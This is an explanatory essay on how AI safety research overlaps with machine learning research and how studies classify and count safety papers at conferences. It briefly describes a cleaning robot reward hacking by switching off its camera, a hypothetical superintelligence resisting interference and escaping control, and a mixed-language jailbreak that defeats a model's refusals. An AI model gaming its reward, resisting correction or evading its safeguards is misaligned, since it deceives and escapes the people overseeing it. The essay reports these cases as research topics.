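# How Far AI Safety Researchers and Machine Learning Researchers Overlap, and How Much Machine Learning Research Addresses Risk from AI

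## The two research communities and what overlap between them means

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and nearly everything now called artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Safety researchers mostly train machine learning models, test them and study how they work internally, and many publish at machine learning conferences. Yet people commonly speak of two communities with different founding texts, funders and worries. How true that is depends on what counts as safety and what "overlap" means, and researchers haven't agreed on either.

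### How machine learning research works

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through large annual conferences, which do the job that journals do in most sciences. The three biggest general ones are NeurIPS (neural information processing systems), ICML (machine learning) and ICLR (learning representations). AAAI covers AI more widely, while ACL and EMNLP cover natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. NeurIPS began in 1987 with about 600 people and 90 papers. Its 2026 main track has 7,896 papers, compared with 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026, *NeurIPS 2026*). Most of that growth is recent, as the NeurIPS main track had only 1,898 papers in 2020 (Silva and Oduro, 2026, *Whose Safety?*). The number of NeurIPS papers on a topic could therefore have quadrupled in those six years without the topic's share of papers rising.

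Papers get into the main track through peer review. Authors submit by a fixed deadline, other researchers score the papers, and the conference's chairs decide which to accept. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the chairs accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, just under a quarter. The process is slow by the field's standards. For the December 2026 meeting, full papers were due on 6 May and decisions were scheduled for 24 September. The conference also hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme, each with its own organisers and usually a lighter review. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals. Journals review papers all year but play a minor part, and the programme that NeurIPS (2026) announced included only 88 journal papers.

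Few researchers wait for peer review or a conference before reading each other's work. They post preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) on public servers such as arXiv. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says in Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that by the time a conference opens, most of its audience has already seen the important papers.

Researchers work at both universities and companies, and the balance has shifted towards companies. Less than a decade ago, a university could afford to train a language model. Training one of the leading models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer, and only a few companies can afford that many. Company researchers publish at the same conferences as academics, but their employers decide what they can publish, and firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind became more restrictive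 from about 2022. Any count of published papers therefore omits research that companies kept private, including research on safety.

### How AI safety arose

The worry about AI risk came from outside machine learning. Around 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that sets out to make as many paperclips as possible and ruins everything else in the process. The argument behind this example is roughly that a machine could one day become a superintelligence, able to outthink people at nearly everything. It would pursue the goal its designers gave it, which may not be the one they intended. Gathering resources and resisting interference would help it reach nearly any goal, so it would have reason to do both. A small mistake in the goal could then be disastrous and impossible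 to correct.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the slightly different conclusions that Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew. Bostrom held that the possible outcomes, good or bad, are so extreme that work on controlling a superintelligence has to come before building one. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone.

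Most academics wanted little to do with AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they saw people worried about risk from AI as "very fringe". In the summer of 2016 the White House held four symposia on AI. Conn (2016) watched all of them for the Future of Life Institute and noted in *Transcript* how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Still, a 2015 open letter on making AI beneficial while avoiding its pitfalls drew 8,600 signatures, many of them from AI researchers, though its wording was so mild that we can infer little about what the signers feared.

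In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues, machine learning researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did more than any other paper to bring the subject into machine learning. They wrote about accidents, where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it does something harmful that nobody expected. They left out superintelligence because they thought such scenarios led to speculative, imprecise discussion. The paper sets out five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

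- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that way is faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for a tidy room by switching off its own camera, so that it sees no mess.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
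- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. Amodei and colleagues found a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, written by people who had never thought of themselves as working on AI safety. They found far less on side effects and reward hacking. The agenda was therefore partly new and partly a new name for work that machine learning researchers were already doing, which is a large part of why the line between the two fields is so hard to draw now.

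Silva and Oduro counted safety papers in the main tracks of ten conferences, using a narrow definition of safety, and found 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The most likely cause of this growth is the arrival of language models that millions of people used and that researchers could probe directly, though a count of papers is not enough to establish that. Money and recruitment also played a part. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how several separate groups came together around the ideas of existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. On a talk page at CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, the same research team describes the resulting community as spread across industry, universities and policy organisations, so a person's employer is a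 poor guide to whether they belong to it.

### AI ethics

AI ethics is a third community, which studies harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. It grew out of studies of systems already in use. Researchers showed, for example, that commercial face-analysis software made more errors on some groups of people than on others, and that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. The field has had its own conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, could take their ethics papers directly from two sets of proceedings but had to assemble their safety papers from an earlier review and the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

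When an AI system fails, safety researchers tend to look for an objective that somebody specified wrongly, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions and the data and ask whose interests the objective served. Roytburg and Miller identify two complaints that divide the fields. Ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming today, and safety researchers object that "justice" and "inclusivity" are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. The fields still have much in common. Both want to see inside opaque models, and both want people to be able to supervise them.

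### A narrow and a broad definition of safety

The narrow definition of AI safety covers research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Aligning a system means making it pursue what people intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Silva and Oduro, who criticize the safety field for ignoring racism, chose a version of this definition because the leading AI companies' own safety frameworks follow it.

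The broad definition covers research on making any AI system work as intended with few harmful side effects. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University wrote it to include many plausible ideas of safety. ETO warns that its figures are estimates because there is no objective definition of safety research, and that readers with a more specific idea of safety may have different research in mind.

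Both definitions take in a paper on training a chatbot to follow human values. They part over a paper on keeping a street-sign detector accurate in fog. ETO counts it, since robustness is on its list; Silva and Oduro put it in a separate class for the reliability of ordinary systems. Applying the two sets of rules to a few more topics gives this:

| Topic of the paper | Narrow (Silva and Oduro) | Broad (ETO) |
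|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to follow human values | Safety | Safety |
| Robustness of a specialised vision model | Reliability | Safety |
| Social bias in a language model | Usually ethics | Safety |
| Policy for highly capable AI | Safety | Usually not safety |
| Privacy-preserving training | Ethics | Usually not safety |

The policy row shows that the narrow definition does not fall entirely within the broad one. ETO looks for research that bears directly on how a system behaves in use, so it tends to leave out public policy and research agendas. Read literally, the exclusion of research agendas would probably remove *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The narrow rules would put much work on distributional shift, one of that paper's five problems, in the reliability class.

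Philosophers have also considered what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a "Catastrophic Conception", on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems, and argues against any sharp line between catastrophic and lesser harms. The alternative it examines, the "Safety Conception", includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would cover most of AI ethics. This definition depends on a project's aim, whereas ETO classifies research by subject matter. If the engineer with the street-sign detector only wanted a higher score, ETO might count the work as safety research even though it wouldn't qualify under the Safety Conception.

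### Four meanings of overlap

When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote about "bridging" safety and ethics, they noticed that the word could mean connecting communities, reconciling worldviews or finding shared problems. "Overlap" between safety and machine learning is at least as slippery. It runs together four questions:

- Do the same people write safety papers and other machine learning papers?
- Do both kinds of paper appear in the same venues?
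- Do they study the same topics?
- Do their authors share the same concerns?

Author lists help show whether the two communities share people, and conference proceedings help show whether they share venues. Comparing topics requires reading many abstracts, which is now usually done by a language model. Concerns are the hardest to study because papers often leave them out. In Silva and Oduro's collection, 37% of the safety papers mentioned no harm in the abstract. Finding out what researchers worry about more or less requires asking them.

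Imagine a university group of four people who work on making language models cheaper to run. A student notices that a prompt in two mixed languages gets a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. This is a jailbreak, an input that defeats the restrictions a developer trained into a model. The group publishes the finding at EMNLP and returns to its usual work. None of the four has taken money from a safety organisation, trained at one or written with anyone who works at one. This is overlap in people, venues and topics, and the paper counts as safety research under either definition. But the paper doesn't show whether the group shares safety researchers' concerns. The four may worry a great deal about loss of control, or they may think the idea is silly and have found the jailbreak interesting as a technical problem.

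The answers can differ in the other direction too. A researcher at a non-profit may study deception in language models, post the results on a web forum and never submit them to a conference. That researcher shares methods and perhaps topics with machine learning researchers, but not a venue. A professor who fears a catastrophe may publish only theorems about optimisation, in which case only a survey would reveal the concern.

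This hazard also arises in real studies. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across safety and ethics and concluded that the two fields are deeply divided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers in the same two fields are about and found real differences, but also substantial common ground on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Both can be right, since co-authorship, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, measures social separation and may miss ideas that spread through reading.

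Even for a single question about overlap, the percentage depends on which group it is measured against, because safety is a much smaller field. Suppose that 1,000 people write machine learning papers of all kinds, that 50 of them write on safety, and that 45 of those 50 also write on other things. Then 90% of the safety authors also do other machine learning research, but fewer than 5% of the 995 people who do other machine learning research have written on safety.

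## How papers are sorted into safety research and other research

The safety share is the number of safety papers divided by the number of all papers in the same set, so calculating it requires deciding which papers are about safety. Publishers don't sort papers this way. ETO notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and that none of the leading repositories has a single category for it.

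In 2020 two people compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* by hand. It catalogues research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world drastically. They asked safety organisations for their papers and followed the references in review articles. They aimed for near-complete coverage of only 17 organisations, which gave them about 360 items from 2016 to 2020. A machine learning researcher objected in the comments that the list favoured those organisations. It included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but left out one without them by the same first author, from the same year and with four times the citations. One of the compilers conceded that they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers. Because a catalogue compiled this way mainly covers work from safety organisations, it's a poor guide to how much safety research other people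 do.

Later studies take all the papers published in a set of venues and use a program called a classifier to assign each one to a category, usually based on its title and abstract. Four of these procedures are the most relevant here.

### A classifier trained on human judgements

ETO's staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one as safety research or not, using ETO's broad definition. Some of the articles came from AI research in general, and others came from conferences, workshops and code repositories where safety work was likely to appear, so the sample was not random. According to ETO's *Documentation*, colleagues using the same written definition independently labeled 256 of the articles again and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

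Because 2,806 examples are not many to learn from, ETO used weak supervision, a technique in which researchers write many crude labeling rules and combine their votes. ETO tested its rules on articles with known answers and kept only those with at least 74% precision (the share of a rule's labels that were correct). Of the final 83 rules, 69 were based on particular words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and 14 on which cluster of similarly worded articles it fell into. The average article received about five votes, and the votes conflicted on roughly a tenth of articles.

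Software combined the votes into provisional labels for the annotated articles and for 15,000 unannotated AI articles. ETO then trained the classifier, a simple statistical model, on most of those labels. It ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles on every subject.

On annotated articles that ETO had set aside for testing, the classifier's precision was 73.1%, so about one in four of the articles it flagged were not safety research. Its recall, the share of the real safety articles that it flagged, was 79.8%. Wrongly flagged articles and missed ones partly cancel in a count, and the classifier flagged about 109 articles for every 100 that the annotators had marked as safety research. The total can therefore be nearly right even when many individual labels are wrong, so the classifier is good enough for estimating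 the share of safety research but less suitable for compiling a reading list.

Some of ETO's rules used the publication year as a clue. This is reasonable for sorting articles, because a recent AI article is more likely to be about safety than an old one. But if the classifier learned to favour recent articles, it overstates how much safety research has grown.

### Keywords followed by a language model

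For their December 2025 study of co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for safety papers and ethics papers. The set covers 2020 to 2025 but lacks the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. It includes workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials where these appeared in a conference's proceedings.

Lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords were drawn from literature surveys of the two fields and reviewed by two graduate researchers. Some of the safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", rarely appear outside safety research. Others, such as "testing", "validation" and "human feedback", could appear in almost any machine learning abstract. The 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword went on to the next step.

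Roytburg and Miller tested the lists on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 papers about neither. The safety keywords caught 90.7% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords caught 80% of the ethics papers. The false-positive rates, meaning the share of other papers that matched by mistake, were 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. The safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, which made them easier for the lists to catch. The false-positive rates can't apply to conference papers in general, since only 12.8% of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. The rates may be high because the test counted ethics papers that contained a safety keyword as mistakes, and vice versa.

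The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the main topic of each matched paper as safety, ethics or neither, based on titles and abstracts given to it eight papers at a time. Its instructions defined safety as technical work on making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. This is close to the broad definition, except that it puts social bias under ethics. A method for making language models produce less harmful text would count as safety, but protection against ordinary hacking would not. This step left 6,442 papers.

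The language model kept a much larger share of the matched papers from some conferences than from others. It kept 602 of 613 from ICLR but only 1,038 of 1,970 from NeurIPS. The reason is unclear, since the two conferences publish similar work. Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check could not find safety papers that the keyword lists had missed.

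For their network analysis, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords and scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total it matched across both lists. A paper that scored 1 was labeled "pure" safety, one that scored 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. These labels are therefore sensitive to wording. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a paper about seeing inside a model could be labeled pure safety if it used only the first word, but mixed if it used both.

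### Language models that read every paper

The AI Safety Research Tracker does without keywords. Its creators explain in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) that they had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. That came to 55,794 papers. The model put each one into one of four classes:

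- AI safety, in a narrow sense centred on misalignment and the most advanced systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which takes everything else

It placed 2,328 papers in the safety class. It then assigned each paper to one of 17 topics and rated how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale.

The creators revised the model's instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. They published the instructions and the model's reasoning on every paper, so anyone can look up a paper and dispute the result. They don't report how often the model is right. They also wanted to score how relevant each paper is to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that human judgements could be contradictory too.

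In November 2026, Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 into almost the same four classes as the Tracker. Like the Tracker, they used DeepSeek models, but a slightly later version. Because the two methods are so similar, a match between their figures and the Tracker's would be weaker confirmation than a match between two studies designed independently.

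Silva and Oduro's main addition is a second reading. In the first reading, a model sorted all the papers into the four classes and was told to choose safety or ethics whenever it was unsure. They tuned this step for recall because a later step could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover papers that had been dropped. The first reading kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

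For the second reading, a model received instructions of about 4,100 words, including worked examples of difficult cases such as attacks on language models compared with attacks on narrower systems. It rated how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, giving 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to others and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped papers that scored 1 from the study. This "motivation gate" cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182 and the ethics papers from 5,202 to 4,226. The model could suggest a different class for a paper, but Silva and Oduro recorded these suggestions without reclassifying the papers. A reliability paper that the screen had put under safety would therefore stay there if it passed the gate. Reading closely only the papers selected by the screen cost about 81% less than reading every paper closely.

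Silva and Oduro's gate relies on what authors choose to put in their abstracts. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* deliberately did not require papers to mention the safety of transformative AI, because its compilers wanted to find researchers at institutions where such talk would seem too weird. A paper by such a researcher might well fail the gate, while a paper whose abstract opens with a sentence about safety because the topic is fashionable has a better chance of passing.

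### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving samples of the papers to Gemma 4, a language model from a different family, with the same instructions. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper should pass the first screen and 85% of the time on the motivation gate.

Plain agreement can flatter, though. Two people who each call 95% of papers "not safety" at random, without reading any, will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

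$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each judge assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

The models' agreement, measured by kappa, is 0.89 on the first screen but only 0.46 on the motivation gate. Silva and Oduro say the gate scores lower because 77% of the screened papers pass it, so the models would often agree by chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa can mislead once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases.

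But the 77% is only part of the explanation. If both models had passed 77% of papers, chance agreement would be 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, and kappa would be 0.58. To get down to 0.46, chance agreement has to be about 72%, which means that Gemma must have passed about 91% of the papers. The following split of 200 papers, a reconstruction from the published figures, fits all of them:

| | Gemma passed | Gemma dropped | Total |
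|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek passed | 153 | 1 | 154 |
| DeepSeek dropped | 29 | 17 | 46 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The models agree on 170 of the 200 papers, or 85%. They would agree on 72% of the papers by chance, both passing 0.77 × 0.91 of them and both dropping 0.23 × 0.09. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46.

Silva and Oduro also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement in a way that stays low when one label dominates. The result looks much better, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that the usual scale for kappa does not apply to AC1, so we can't call 0.79 "substantial". AC1 also doesn't resolve the problem in the table. The gate is meant to drop papers, and Gemma would have dropped only 17 of the 46 that DeepSeek dropped. If Gemma had been used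 for the gate, roughly 7,600 safety and ethics papers would have passed instead of 6,408.

One of the two authors read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about the gate and sided with DeepSeek on 29. This is the better defence of the gate, because it suggests Gemma was too lenient, at least by the authors' own understanding of their rules. But it's one person's judgement from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed.

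People don't necessarily do better. ETO's staff agreed on 75% of the articles they marked twice. That works out to a kappa of about 0.42, slightly below the motivation gate's, if about 31% of those articles were safety articles, the share that ETO's test scores imply for its test set. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between their two annotators, but this is almost certainly plain agreement, with no correction for chance, because they also say that the annotators agreed on 111 of 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925.

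### Why rare categories produce false positives

Even an accurate classifier can overcount safety papers when they are rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 papers are about safety, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It finds 190 safety papers but also flags 196 of the 9,800 others. Slightly more than half of the 386 flagged papers are about something else, and the estimated safety share is 3.9%, almost double the true 2%.

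In general, if $b$ is the true share of safety papers, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is small, the second term dominates the denominator, so precision depends heavily on $f$. False positives also distort trends. If the true share rises from 2% to 8%, the classifier in the example will report a rise from 3.9% to 9.4%. The true share quadruples, but the measured share grows by a factor of less than 2.5 because false positives inflate the early figure. In any study that goes back to 2019 or 2020, when safety papers were scarcest, this distortion is greatest at the start of the series.

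It also means that precision measured in one set of papers doesn't carry over to another. ETO's published scores imply that its classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the test articles that were not about safety. At that rate, in a collection where only 2% of articles are about safety, the classifier would produce eight false positives for every safety article it correctly identified. The actual rate should be much lower, since ETO chose many of the annotated articles because they might be about safety, and most AI articles are easier to rule out. Estimating how much lower would require a random sample from the full collection.

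A second reading can remove most of the false positives. In the example, the classifier flagged 386 papers, about half of which were actually safety research. If a second, equally accurate classifier reads only those 386, it will keep about 180 of the safety papers and 4 of the others. This is the main advantage of a two-step procedure, whether the first step uses keywords or a language model. But the calculation assumes that the two steps make unrelated mistakes. Two DeepSeek models reading the same abstract probably make some of the same mistakes, and so might a keyword list and a language model if both treat the word "safe" as a sign of safety research.

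A second reading can't recover safety papers that the first one missed, and misses are hard to detect among so many papers. Silva and Oduro's screen dropped 60,916 papers. They checked 200 of these and found none that had been wrongly dropped, although the author read only those on which the two models disagreed. If 1% of the dropped papers were dropped wrongly, a random sample of 200 would still contain no mistakes about 13% of the time. That 1% would be about 600 papers, a sizable number next to the 2,182 safety papers they confirmed, even if some of the 600 were about ethics.

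### The same papers sorted twice

How much do the definitions themselves matter? We can get a fairly direct answer because Silva and Oduro looked up Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own data. Of the 5,446 papers that came from conferences in both studies, they matched 4,317 by title, venue and year. They then compared Roytburg and Miller's category for each paper with the class it had received in their own first screen:

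| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree about which papers are ethics research, but they agree on only about 514 of 1,882 safety papers (27%). Even this figure overstates their agreement, because it uses the classes from before the motivation gate. If the gate removed these papers at the same rate as other safety papers, fewer than a fifth of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers would count as safety in Silva and Oduro's final figures.

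The disagreement is concentrated at machine learning conferences. Silva and Oduro classified 96.6% of the matched papers from FAccT, an ethics conference, as either ethics or safety, but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. Papers at an ethics conference tend to be explicitly about harm to people. A technical paper at NeurIPS can use many words from the safety list without being about the dangers of advanced AI.

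Robustness, the ability to keep working when inputs are unusual or hostile, accounts for much of the gap. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "AI robustness" and "out-of-distribution" (unlike the data a system was trained on), and they tell the language model that safety includes robustness. Silva and Oduro count robustness to attack as safety in a language model or an agent (a system that acts on its own), but as reliability in a narrow image classifier. They also classify uncertainty estimation, which indicates when a model may be wrong, as reliability.

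Explainability is harder to classify because Silva and Oduro divide it three ways. Research that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety, even if it studies a toy model. A method for explaining individual decisions of a narrow or deployed model counts as reliability, and an explanation meant for the people affected by a decision counts as ethics. These distinctions are hard to draw from an abstract, and the 344 explainability papers are spread across all four of Silva and Oduro's classes. Roytburg and Miller treat all explainability as safety.

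The 32.1% in general machine learning is the most surprising number in the table. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. When a system learns only from records of past decisions, it tends to overrate actions that the records barely cover, and conservative methods lower its ratings of those actions. Designers may well call the resulting system safe because it is more cautious, but often they mainly want it to perform better. Some other cautious reinforcement learning is meant to stop a system from doing damage while it learns. This is safe exploration, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An abstract might not make clear which of the two a paper is about.

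Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition add the reliability class to the safety class. Even then, the two classes together hold only 58% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety. Most of the rest are in general machine learning.

The comparison also can't show how many safety papers Roytburg and Miller left out, because it starts from the papers they kept. The table implies that Silva and Oduro's first screen classed about 680 of the matched papers as safety papers, but that screen found 3,172 in total. Some of the difference comes from the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, which Roytburg and Miller did not have, and some from titles that failed to match. Roytburg and Miller's keywords or language model probably also rejected a fair number of papers that Silva and Oduro would call safety papers.

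### The case for each boundary

Supporters of a broad boundary can point out that safety researchers drew it themselves. Distributional shift and safe exploration were on the list in 2016, and Silva and Oduro acknowledge that older technical agendas count robustness as safety. The researcher who criticised the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* made another argument, using the example of verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a neural network will behave within certain limits. People worried about advanced AI had long been interested in verification. The researcher said that if a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on it and academics had ignored them, the database would surely have listed their papers. Instead, two early academic papers presented promising methods, many others built on them, and the compilers considered some of this work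 too focused on the near term to belong. It seems perverse to leave out successful research that would have been counted if it had failed to catch on.

The compiler who replied was willing to leave out both for consistency. They doubted that the robustness papers belonged because such work would still happen if nobody did research to make transformative AI safe. This is the best argument for a narrow boundary. If we want to know how much work people do because they worry about advanced AI, we shouldn't count work they would have done anyway. The critic replied that most of the DeepMind papers in the database would also fail that test, and that it's unreasonable to count a paper only if nobody else would have written it within a few years.

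Silva and Oduro's own reasons for a narrow boundary are more practical. They wanted to match the frameworks that govern which risks AI companies act on, and to keep general gains in reliability from counting as safety, since nearly everyone who builds an AI system wants it to be reliable. If the boundary is broad enough, much ordinary engineering counts as safety research, and the safety and machine learning communities overlap almost by definition.

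Under the narrow definition, Silva and Oduro's rule for attacks depends on the kind of system, so a group that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would move from reliability research to safety research even if its methods and motives stayed the same. Many machine learning researchers switched to language models in those years, so some of the growth in safety research under this definition must come from people who changed the systems they tested but not their reasons for testing them. Under a broad definition, their earlier papers would also have counted as safety research.

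## What share of AI research is about safety

Published estimates of the share of AI research that is about safety range from about 2% to about 12%. The lowest estimate uses a broad definition of safety, which should include more papers, yet narrow definitions give 6% to 8% for the most recent years. We can mostly explain this discrepancy by comparing the figures over the same years and checking each one's denominator.

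### Safety in all English-language AI research

ETO's counts cover the widest range of research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, again about 2%. Both counts use ETO's broad definition and leave out non-public research and articles published only in Chinese.

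The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, rising 312%. ETO attributes the unchanged 2% share to the growth of AI research as a whole. But 2% is a rounded average over six years, and it would be the same if the share had risen from 1.5% to 2.5% in that time. The share probably rose somewhat. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that from 2019 to 2024, research on medical applications, one of the largest areas of AI research, grew 213%, and work on autonomy, such as self-driving vehicles, grew 165%. Safety grew faster than either, though over a slightly earlier period. Articles on large language models grew faster still, by 886%.

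We can estimate the share for 2019 to 2024 from ETO's newer figures. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation and puts them at 21% of the world total, so the total must be about 56,000. It also reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all English-language AI research, which makes about 2 million AI articles altogether. Then

$$\frac{11{,}829 / 0.21}{200{,}000 / 0.10} \approx \frac{56{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 2.8\%$$

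This is an estimate from rounded numbers, not a figure that ETO published. The numerator is fairly certain. Germany's 2,588 articles are 5% of the total after rounding, which together with the American figures puts the total between about 55,000 and 57,500. The denominator is less certain because it relies on figures given as "nearly" and "roughly". If medicine's real share is between 9% and 11%, safety's is between 2.5% and 3.1%.

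This does not prove that the share rose from 2% to 3%. The earlier "about 2%" may have been rounded from 2.4%, and ETO changed its data between the editions, with a wider classification of research fields. A bigger worry is that the classifier may mislabel articles. If it wrongly flags 1% of the AI articles unrelated to safety, that is more than 19,000 articles, about a third of the 56,000, though the safety articles it misses would offset some of them.

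### Safety at the large conferences

Silva and Oduro's ten conferences are a much smaller and more uniform set. Their yearly totals, with 2021 and 2022 worked out together by subtraction, show how narrowly defined safety research grew in the main tracks:

| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
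| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

From 2020 to 2025 the number of safety papers grew 38-fold but their share grew only 13-fold. The conferences themselves account for the difference, since they accepted 2.9 times as many papers at the end as at the start:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1{,}282}{34}}_{37.7} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{20{,}160}{6{,}946}}_{2.9} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{6.36\%}{0.49\%}}_{13.0}$$

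If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025. The 38-fold figure shows how much more safety research there is to read, but it's almost three times too large as a measure of how much the field's priorities changed.

Even the 13-fold figure is fragile, because it rests on 34 papers from 2020. If ten of those were really about something else, the share grew 18-fold. A more lenient rule lowers the multiple. Silva and Oduro report that their first screen classified more papers as safety research, giving a share about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final one in every year. Adding 1.5 points at both ends gives about 2% in 2020 and 8% in 2025, a fourfold rise. They take the roughly constant gap as evidence that the screen's leniency did not create the trend, and they're right, since the share rose by about six percentage points under either rule. The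 rise in points is the better figure to quote, because the multiple depends almost entirely on how strictly one judges a few dozen papers from 2020.

The share rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2023, then by 2.5 points in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025. The ten conferences accepted 5,647 more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and safety papers accounted for 702 of that increase, or about one in eight.

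Silva and Oduro also found that safety overtook AI ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Ethics had grown from 318 papers in 2020 but stayed at 5% to 7% of the total. Reclassifying 35 papers from safety to ethics would reverse the order, and the motivation gate, the weakest step in the procedure, determines the classification of far more papers than that. Safety's lead is much larger without the three conferences devoted to ethics. At the other seven, 6.4% of papers in 2025 were about safety and 4.2% about ethics, a difference of 419 papers.

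The Tracker, which covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, starts a year earlier and ends a year later. Its count of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, so the number grew 111-fold and the share somewhat more than 25-fold. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, but the three conferences have had similar shares, so adding it shouldn't change the 8.3% much. The Tracker's method is so close to Silva and Oduro's that the 8.3% is best read as a continuation of their series.

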